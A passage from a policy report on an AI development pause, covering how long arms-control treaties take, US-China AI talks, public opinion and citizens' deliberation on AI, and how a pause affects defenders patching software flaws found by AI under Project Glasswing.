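The median time from the opening of talks to entry into force was about 4.7 years across the ten agreements. A three-year pause that began when talks opened would have been long enough for four of them: the IAEA, New START, the Iran deal and the Montreal Protocol. If the pause had begun with the first proposal, only New START would have entered into force in time.

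Even these figures are too optimistic, because the list leaves out negotiations that failed. In 1995 governments began negotiating a way to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The United States rejected the draft six and a half years later and the talks collapsed. Also in 1995, diplomats in Geneva agreed to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, but they still have no treaty.

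Statistical studies of negotiating times mostly concern trade. Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012) examined 88 regional trade agreements and found that talks took longer when more countries took part. Caroline Freund and Christine McDaniel's *How Long Does It Take to Conclude a Trade Agreement With the US?* (2016) covered American agreements with 20 countries. On average, it took about a year and a half from the start of talks to signing, and more than three and a half years to implementation. Security treaties may well take longer, since a mistake in one could do a country more than financial harm.

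### What made some agreements fast

New START involved only two countries, and it replaced a treaty that was due to expire in December 2009. American and Russian inspectors had been visiting each other's bases for 15 years, so the negotiators could reuse many of the definitions and procedures.

The Montreal Protocol also built on a 1985 framework convention, which committed governments to cooperate on the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. Two months after it was signed, scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. A few companies made most of the chemicals responsible, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits from 1986. The protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply.

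Slow negotiations can also end quickly. Talks on a test ban had lasted nearly five years when American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the final text in under two weeks, after deciding to leave out underground tests. The INF talks stopped for more than 15 months after Soviet negotiators walked out. But in February 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, dropped his demand that the treaty be tied to limits on American missile defences, and the two sides signed within ten months. In such cases, negotiators spend most of their time waiting for leaders to want the same thing, and extra months of drafting do little to bring that about.

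Ratification rules also strongly affect how quickly a treaty takes effect. The Partial Test Ban needed ratification only by its three original parties and took effect 66 days after it was signed. The Comprehensive Test Ban must be ratified by 44 named countries, so any one of them can block it. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries. During the wait, a preparatory commission hired and trained inspectors, who started work within weeks of the convention's entry into force.

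An AI treaty could need very few ratifications. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. But US ratification needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate. If all 56 Democrats in the new Senate voted for a treaty, they would still need 11 Republicans. President Obama avoided a Senate vote on the Iran deal by not making it a treaty, which saved time but made it easier for his successor to leave the deal.

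### The freeze with Iran

The 2013 interim deal with Iran is a rare example of governments arranging a pause specifically to gain time for talks. Iran said its nuclear programme was peaceful, but the United States and its allies feared that Iran was getting close to being able to build a bomb, and that it would keep installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while diplomats talked. In November 2013 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to hold its programme roughly in place for six months from 20 January 2014.

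Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, diluted or converted its more highly enriched stock, and installed no more centrifuges. It also suspended the main work on a reactor that could have produced plutonium. IAEA inspectors got daily access to its two enrichment plants. In return, Iran received sanctions relief worth about $7 billion, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil revenue, released in instalments. Most sanctions on its oil and banks stayed in place.

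Six months wasn't enough to reach a final deal, so the negotiators extended the freeze by four months in July 2014 and by another seven in November. They reached an outline agreement in April 2015 but then needed three more extensions of a few days each before announcing the final deal on 14 July. The freeze stayed in place until that deal took effect on 16 January 2016, having lasted almost two years.

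Under the final deal, Iran cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds and kept only a small stock of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, less than 28 months after it took effect. The full agreement lasted only about four months longer than the freeze that had made it possible. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

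The freeze worked well as a way to gain time for talks. Iran couldn't strengthen its position by stalling, and it still badly wanted a final deal because most sanctions remained. Each extension had an end date, so the governments regularly had to decide whether the talks were worth continuing. The public talks also built on months of secret meetings between American and Iranian officials in Oman.

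In the Iran nuclear negotiations, only Iran froze its programme, and the other countries rewarded it for doing so. In an AI pause between the United States and China, both sides would have to stop, and neither would have sanctions to lift as a reward for finishing the negotiations, so they would need some other reason to finish.

### Talks between the United States and China

No government has opened formal talks on limiting frontier AI development, so such an agreement is still in the first of the four stages. The United States and China are discussing more modest measures.

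At a September summit in Washington, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". Their stated aims include preventing misunderstandings and sharing good methods for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

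Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". In the Chinese account in the same article, which is vaguer, Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Neither government seems to have published an agreed text. Xi and President Biden had endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024, so it took two years to reach this broader but apparently unwritten understanding.

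None of this commits either country to slowing down. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

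The incident channel could be ready much sooner than any treaty. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement the following June and had the line working by the end of August. But an AI channel has to deal with a harder problem, because an AI agent could break into another country's systems without anyone ordering it to. In the Straits Times article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such a break-in wasn't a deliberate attack. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks what counts as an incident and who will sit at each end of the line.

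Officials could work on these questions without a pause in AI development. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found particularly clear gaps in how countries share information about AI risks and practise responding to them. A joint exercise built around an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would test the channel for sharing information before countries need it.

AI diplomacy between the United States and China also depends on their wider relationship. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the two countries still disagree over AI chip exports, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could easily stop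 too.

### The United Nations and China's new organisation

The United Nations has moved faster by avoiding treaties. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly set its terms in August 2025. The panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, ten months after the Assembly's resolution. Governments discussed the report the following week in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms and plan a fuller report next year.

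The UN's scientific panel on AI can inform governments but can't restrict anyone. One of its main messages supports the case for more time. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. It also found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Their diplomats would therefore depend on others' assessments when negotiating limits.

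China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). The agreement went from proposal to signature in slightly less than a year, faster than any of the ten agreements in the table. In November China became the first country to ratify it, and by then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

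The agreement may not be in force yet. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says it takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting it. But members have already held a first summit in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

WAICO probably came together quickly because it requires little of its members. Anna Sytnik, a Russian expert on the BRICS group of large emerging economies, writes in *Интеллектуальное большинство* that each member has one vote and that a two-thirds majority can decide if members fail to reach consensus. WAICO covers only civilian AI and has no permanent independent body of scientists. It has no members from the G7 or the European Union. China has offered developing countries 5,000 training places and has offered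 30 of those countries a weather-warning system. These offers help spread AI but don't limit its development.

WAICO could still affect talks on a slowdown. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue, said in an interview carried by allAfrica that developing countries fear falling so far behind in AI that they can't catch up. A treaty that offered them only restrictions would struggle to compete with an organisation that offers training and technology.

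### Proposals for stronger institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would certify and monitor national AI regulators. A second agreement would allow only countries with certified regulators to import advanced chips. Belfield expects these institutions to take "years or decades" to build, starting with shared model evaluations and working up to trial data centre inspections. He also proposes that the United States and its allies eventually train frontier models together.

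Access to chips is a strong incentive because so few companies can supply them. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive nuclear goods under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. But China, whose cooperation matters most, now designs and makes AI chips of its own, so the threat of losing access is weakest there. Belfield also acknowledges that the approach would work less well if better algorithms let developers train frontier models with fewer chips.

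Under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly control new chips and raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. Other countries could join later with little say, in return for access to the models and a share of the wealth. The forecasters think China would accept because it is behind, and an enforced tie would be better for it than losing.

An opinion article in The Brussels Times (2026) argues that China has good reasons to refuse a slowdown. China seems to be narrowing the gap in advanced models and is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so a slowdown would limit it just as its advantages grew. The disagreement is partly about who would win the race without an agreement. Chinese leaders have less reason to accept a tie if they expect to catch up soon, but a tie would be easier for them to accept than Amodei's plan, which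 combines pacing with tighter export controls.

### Does a pause help negotiators?

Negotiators, like regulators, would find it easier to finish their work if models changed more slowly. If a new generation came out every six months, negotiators would have to keep up with about five generations in the median 2.7 years between the start of talks and signature. Without a pause, the balance of power between the two countries would also keep shifting, and a government that expected to be stronger next year would have a reason to wait.

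But a pause could also reduce the pressure to reach an agreement. The nuclear powers negotiated throughout their testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and failed to agree on a treaty. They succeeded 23 months after it ended, following the Cuban missile crisis and the heaviest year of nuclear testing in history. Verification was a serious obstacle in both periods, so the moratorium wasn't the only reason for the delay. But it probably made signing less urgent, because each side had already got the other to stop testing without having to accept inspectors.

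The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) talks succeeded without a pause in missile deployments. In March 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced a freeze on new medium-range missiles aimed at western Europe and invited NATO to hold off on its own. The Soviet Union already had about 300 of its newest missiles, while NATO had yet to deploy its planned ones. President Reagan refused because a freeze would have preserved the Soviet advantage. NATO began deploying its missiles in late 1983, and four years later the two sides agreed to eliminate the whole class. Chinese officials could similarly object to an AI pause that preserved an American lead.

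The Iran freeze is the best evidence on the other side, but the governments had already agreed on enough to negotiate the freeze itself. With so few cases, the safest conclusion is that a pause helps negotiators most when both countries still want something that only the final agreement would give them. In an AI pause, this might be the right to inspect each other's data centres, because each government would worry more about secret projects as algorithms improved. A government that was cheating would instead want the talks to drag on.

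The deadline in *Plan A* is longer. Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* that agreements tend to collapse if they last long enough. New START and its predecessor lasted decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. Alexander thinks the United States and China should plan to get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two. The Iran deal suggests even this may be optimistic if a change of president can end the agreement.

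If the United States and China opened formal talks in January 2027 and moved as fast as the New START negotiators, they could have a treaty in force by autumn 2028. At the median pace, it would take them until autumn 2031. A two-year pause starting with the talks would last until the treaty was in force only at the faster pace, which the New START negotiators reached with the help of a previous treaty and years of inspections.

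Governments could prepare now by negotiating a framework convention on AI like the 1985 agreement on ozone. It could set up a secretariat, define terms and require regular meetings without limiting any model. Even governments that oppose a slowdown might accept that, and it would leave less to negotiate if they later changed their minds. With the ozone framework already in place, negotiators completed the Montreal Protocol in nine and a half months.

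## Public understanding, deliberation and consent

A government can more easily abandon an AI agreement that its voters don't care about. Some advocates of a slowdown therefore want more time for the public as well as for negotiators.

More time might bring public understanding, deliberation and legitimacy. Understanding means that more people know what AI can do and what the choices are. Deliberation means that people decide after hearing evidence and arguing with others who disagree. Legitimacy means that the people a decision affects have had a fair say in it. Each can occur without the others. Well-informed people may have no influence over what companies build, a hundred people can deliberate without anyone else noticing, and voters can give a government a mandate on AI while knowing little about it.

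### The argument from consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift the prohibition only after scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and kept under control, and there was "strong public buy-in". In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute objected that companies were pursuing dangerous technology without broad public consent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

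The condition requiring public buy-in goes further than most calls for a pause, because developers would have to wait until the public wanted superintelligence, even if every expert thought it was safe.

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery helps explain why someone might think that building it requires public consent. A surgeon who is sure that an operation is a good idea still needs the patient's consent. Superintelligence could kill everyone or take away their control over their lives, yet a few companies are deciding whether to build it. Other people can't opt out of the danger or vote the companies' managers out of office, so if nobody can undo the result, they need to have their say beforehand.

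Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if someone can prevent or limit the decision in time. They also distinguish answerability, where somebody has to explain a decision, from accountability, where the explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty. By that standard, consulting people about a plan they can't change doesn't give them a fair say.

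Many political philosophers think that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. That seems absurd for a local bus route, but more reasonable for superintelligence, which might affect everyone. Under the same principle, Americans can't consent to building it on behalf of Indians or Nigerians.

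The best reply to a consent requirement is that waiting needs consent too. If superintelligence would cure diseases, a majority that blocks it denies a cure to some people who would gladly have taken the risk. Nobody held a vote before introducing electricity or the internet. No institution can obtain the whole world's consent, and China's government doesn't let its citizens vote on such matters, so a consent rule might in practice bind only democracies. There is also no agreed measure of "buy-in", so officials who liked the prohibition could keep it in place by asking for ever more support.

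These are good reasons not to require the express consent of a majority, and the lack of a measure is a serious problem for anyone writing an exit condition. These reasons are less persuasive against a weaker requirement, that elected legislatures decide instead of company boards. Governments could regulate electricity as it spread over decades, which might be impossible with superintelligence. The weaker requirement would also apply to a pause, because a few companies that privately agreed to stop would be deciding for everyone, just as they are now.

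### What Americans say they want

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and more of them favour a slowdown than oppose one. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), Pew Research Center (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) report three of the best recent surveys, all of which use randomly recruited panels. The table adds a Reuters/Ipsos poll from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and the NBC exit poll described in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. All the dates are in 2026.

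| Poll | Sample | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September (The Straits Times) | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Same poll | Same | Should the US put safe and responsible development first, or staying ahead of the world? | Safety 73%, staying ahead 23% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September (Labow) | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too quickly 64%, about right 25%, too slowly 8% |
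| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | How does "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" make you feel? | More concerned than excited 52%, equally both 37%, more excited 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
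| NBC exit poll, November (Nazzaro and Frazin) | Midterm voters | How much did data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | Crucial 23%, major factor 33% |

The surveys of adults have margins of error between about 2 and 3.5 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the large majorities. The wording might explain some of them, since few people would choose to put safe and responsible development second. None of these questions mentions how long a slowdown would last, what people would give up for it, or whether China would slow down too. 80,000 Hours notes that many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone switching off ChatGPT, which almost no advocate is proposing.

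The Future of Life Institute's own poll has a similar limitation. In figures quoted in the discussion of plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. These figures show strong support for the statement's safety condition, but they are weaker evidence of whether people would insist on public buy-in once scientists were satisfied.

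The election result is even harder to interpret, because voters were mostly reacting to data centres as buildings. They approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres and related construction, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a ban in Ohio, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. In the article's own August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), however, reports that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed local data centres. Even so, voting to restrict local data centres doesn't necessarily mean supporting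 a pause in training.

Worry about AI itself has hardly grown since 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of registered voters in October thought AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, about the same as in August 2025. But opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in about four months this year, according to the Annenberg surveys.

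In December 2025, about eight in ten voters told Fox News that they preferred careful AI development to rapid development, but *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports little agreement on who should regulate it. In the winter Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government to lead, 15% wanted the states to, and a third weren't sure.

### What people know

There is much less evidence on what the public knows. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked adults how much they felt they knew about AI, and 14% said a great deal, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything. The top two answers together made up 45%, compared with 47% in April 2025, so people felt no better informed than they had almost a year earlier.

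People are poor judges of their own knowledge, however, and someone who learns more about AI may realise how much they don't know. Surveys that test knowledge of AI are rarer than those that ask people to rate their own. In December 2022 Pew asked about 11,000 adults to recognise six everyday uses of AI, such as product recommendations and email spam filters, and 30% got all six right. Recognising these uses takes less knowledge than judging a limit on training compute, though the result may be out of date because many people have used a chatbot since then.

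People who use AI often are more hopeful about it. In the summer Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 54% of those who hadn't used it in the past month. Some of this gap probably exists because people who like AI use it more. But 63% of heavy users still thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, so greater familiarity wouldn't necessarily reduce support for regulation.

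A pause would keep what people learn about AI current for longer, but the Quinnipiac figures suggest that people don't learn much about it just because time passes.

### How a deliberative process works

In a citizens' assembly, organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, then select members from those who accept to match the population in age, sex, education and region. The members hear from experts and campaigners on different sides, question them, and talk in small groups with a trained facilitator. They then draft recommendations and vote on them. Organisers usually pay the members because few people could otherwise afford to take part.

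A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, is quicker. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, spend a weekend or so discussing the issue with each other and with experts, and then answer the same questions again. The change in their answers gives some idea of what the public would think if it had the time and information. A control group that doesn't deliberate helps show whether the discussion caused the change.

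The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compared nearly 300 deliberative exercises in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020). Citizens' assemblies had 90 members on average and met for about 19 days spread over 11 months. Deliberative polls had about 226 participants and lasted less than two days, not counting preparation. Britain's climate assembly in 2020 had 108 members, met over six weekends and cost about £520,000, or £4,800 per member. France's climate convention had 150 members and cost more than €5 million.

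A government could hold a national assembly on AI in about a year, for a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI. It wouldn't need a pause to do this, but slower development would make the members' early briefings less likely to be out of date by the final vote.

Such a discussion should cover values as well as facts. In a 2026 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, Americans wanted policy debates to focus slightly more on science (57%) than on the public's values (42%). Scientists may be able to estimate the risk from a new model, but they have no special authority on how much risk other people should accept for its benefits.

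### Deliberations on AI

Existing deliberations on AI have mostly dealt with products and particular harms. In 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held one on AI chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The share who thought AI's effect had been positive rose from about 50% to about 54%.

In late 2025 the Stanford lab worked with several technology companies on a similar forum about AI agents, with about 500 participants in the United States and India. Participants were fairly comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but more cautious about medicine and finance, where they wanted safeguards such as approving an action before the agent took it. Neither forum covered whether companies should build much more capable models at all.

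Taiwan's government used public deliberation to address the narrower problem of fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of famous people. In March 2024 it texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and picked about 450 of the people who volunteered. They discussed possible rules online in groups of about ten. That July, Taiwan passed a law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers and holds them liable if they fail to remove fraudulent advertisements.

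Nobody seems to have published results comparing people's views on pausing frontier AI before and after deliberation, so it is hard to predict whether the share who think a slowdown would be good (55%) would rise or fall after a weekend of it.

### A seven-month halt in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which combines DNA from different organisms. Scientists had already paused some of these experiments themselves, without involving residents. Some people feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings, and on 7 July the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, which it later extended by three months.

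The city set up a review board of residents from outside the field, including a structural engineer, a doctor, a former mayor and a nun who worked in a hospital. They spent more than 100 hours over about four months reading, visiting laboratories and questioning scientists from both sides. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under stricter safeguards than the federal guidelines required. The council made these rules law on 7 February, seven months after the halt began. Many biotechnology companies later set up in the city.

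Cambridge had some advantages that a national pause on AI wouldn't have. The question was narrow, the city could control what happened in its own laboratories, and the board had new federal guidelines to build on. Officials chose the members, so the board had a weaker claim to represent residents than a randomly selected assembly would. But the Cambridge review shows that people without specialist training can work through a difficult technical dispute within months, and that a halt for public review doesn't have to end in a ban.

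### Britain's embryo law

Britain took much longer to decide about research on human embryos and didn't stop the research in the meantime. The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in July 1978. Four years later the government set up a 16-member inquiry of experts and lay people under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In July 1984 the inquiry recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Several members dissented from parts of the report.

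Parliament at first seemed likely to reject embryo research. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have effectively banned it, but opponents used parliamentary procedure to stop the bill. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority, researchers and patients campaigned, and the government consulted the public. In April 1990, just after doctors announced the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease, MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow research on embryos up to 14 days old. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November, and the new regulator started work in August 1991.

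The process took nine years from the start of the inquiry. Parliament probably changed its mind partly because of argument and partly because members saw what the research could do, so a complete halt might have led to a different vote. Britain could also take its time because the science was slow to approach the 14-day limit. Nobody kept a human embryo alive in a laboratory for close to 14 days until 2016, more than 30 years after Warnock proposed the limit. Legislators working on AI couldn't count on the technology taking that long to reach a limit they set.

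### Would more time divide the parties?

A long debate also gives politicians time to turn a question into a test of party loyalty. This happened with climate change in the United States. In 1998 Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had already begun, but ten years later they were more than 30 percentage points apart.

Majorities of both parties want more AI regulation, though support is higher among Democrats. In Reuters' October poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter rules. The partisan divide did not appear to grow between two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, which mostly interviewed the same people about four months apart. The gap between the parties went from 24 points to 22 on whether the government had regulated AI too little, and from 18 to 15 on opposition to local data centres. Both changes are too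 small to mean much.

Four months is a short time, though, and the second survey ended before the most intense part of the campaign. Data centres then became a Democratic issue in several states. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. With so few people sure which party to trust, opinion could still split along party lines if one party adopted a pause as its cause.

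Deliberation may reduce this danger for the people who take part. In September 2019, organisers brought 523 American voters together for a weekend event called America in One Room. Republican support for sending undocumented immigrants back to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%, and Democrats moved away from some of their party's more expensive proposals. But a few hundred people changing their minds doesn't alter an election unless other voters hear about the discussion and trust it.

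### Would governments listen?

Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected three of them almost immediately, and his government weakened many others. Members later gave the government an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their proposals.

Ireland is the usual counterexample. In 2017 a citizens' assembly recommended allowing abortion much more widely. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Changing the constitution required a referendum anyway, so politicians couldn't quietly drop part of the question as the French government had.

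The OECD had follow-up information for 55 deliberative exercises. In about three-quarters of them, public authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11% they carried out none. Authorities that carried out few recommendations were probably less likely to keep records, so the true implementation rate may be lower. Many of the exercises dealt with local planning, where the public body that commissioned them could carry out the recommendations itself. A national assembly on frontier AI would often be advising a government that couldn't carry out its recommendations, because most countries have no frontier developer to regulate.

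## Repairing weaknesses that existing AI exposes

A country with no frontier developer can repair software and tighten controls on dangerous biological materials before many people have AI that can exploit the gaps, even though it can't decide what OpenAI or Anthropic builds.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who used to sit on OpenAI's board, calls the time available for these repairs an "adaptation buffer". It begins when someone first demonstrates an AI capability and ends when it becomes widely accessible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that making the most of these buffers is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Because a given capability takes less computing power to reproduce each year, a government that wanted to stop its spread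 would have to police ever smaller developers.

### How long the buffer lasts

A buffer arguably ends when open-weight models catch up, because anyone can download their weights and remove their safeguards. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of about three months. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December.

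Both estimates are about a year old and measure general ability rather than hacking. If they also held for hacking, an open-weight model would have matched April's Claude Mythos Preview between July and December. There doesn't seem to be a public, independent test showing that one has.

### What a pause does to the buffer

If the leading developers stop, those behind them can still reach today's level. Suppose a leader gains a dangerous capability in January and open-weight developers are six months behind. If the leader pauses in March, the capability still spreads in July.

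A pause gives defenders more time to prepare only for capabilities that nobody has built yet. Suppose the leading developer would have built the next one in January 2028 and everyone else that July. A one-year pause moves the first date to January 2029. It moves the second to July 2029 only if the followers stay six months behind, which is unlikely if they keep working while the leader is paused. If they have caught up by the time the pause ends, many developers could gain the new capability at almost the same time. Defenders would have had an extra year to prepare, but they might have no time to study the actual capability before it became widespread.

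Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on the repair. A government can pass a law on DNA orders before AI gets better at biology. But if only a more capable model can find a software flaw, defenders can't fix it until that model exists, and they need to have the model before attackers do.

A pause could also slow the spread of today's capabilities if it covered developers who are still behind, which would require governments to set the limit below the best existing models. The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4's level, so developers who were behind could have kept catching up.

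### Project Glasswing

A developer can also create a buffer by giving a model to defenders first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it thought could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It launched the scheme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase (Anthropic, 2026).

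About 50 organisations had access to Project Glasswing at first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added around 150 more on 2 June, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the project reached a tiny fraction of them.

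The partners found flaws very quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also used Claude to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone may use and change and which volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from Anthropic and from a message by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

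| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23, so the backlog tripled. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken or duplicate others, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers don't announce.

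### Checking and repairing

Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits how many flaws it can report. It paid six outside firms to check whether the flaws the project found were real. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 candidates and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed.

The company has since moved some of this work to the maintainers, sending them more than 3,200 reports without an outside check, in some cases because they had asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. One project can't establish the overall error rate, but it shows how unchecked reports use up the time of the people who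 have to write the patches.

In May Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. This probably makes repair look faster than it was, because the average leaves out unpatched flaws, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws. They had paid staff and didn't have to wait for someone outside the company to accept a report.

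The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that Anthropic is asking for trust while withholding the data needed to judge its claims (Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Mozilla's results and the British institute's tests suggest that the model was a real advance. But if Schneier is even partly right about other models, attackers using them could already find some of the same flaws, and the buffer was shorter than it looked.

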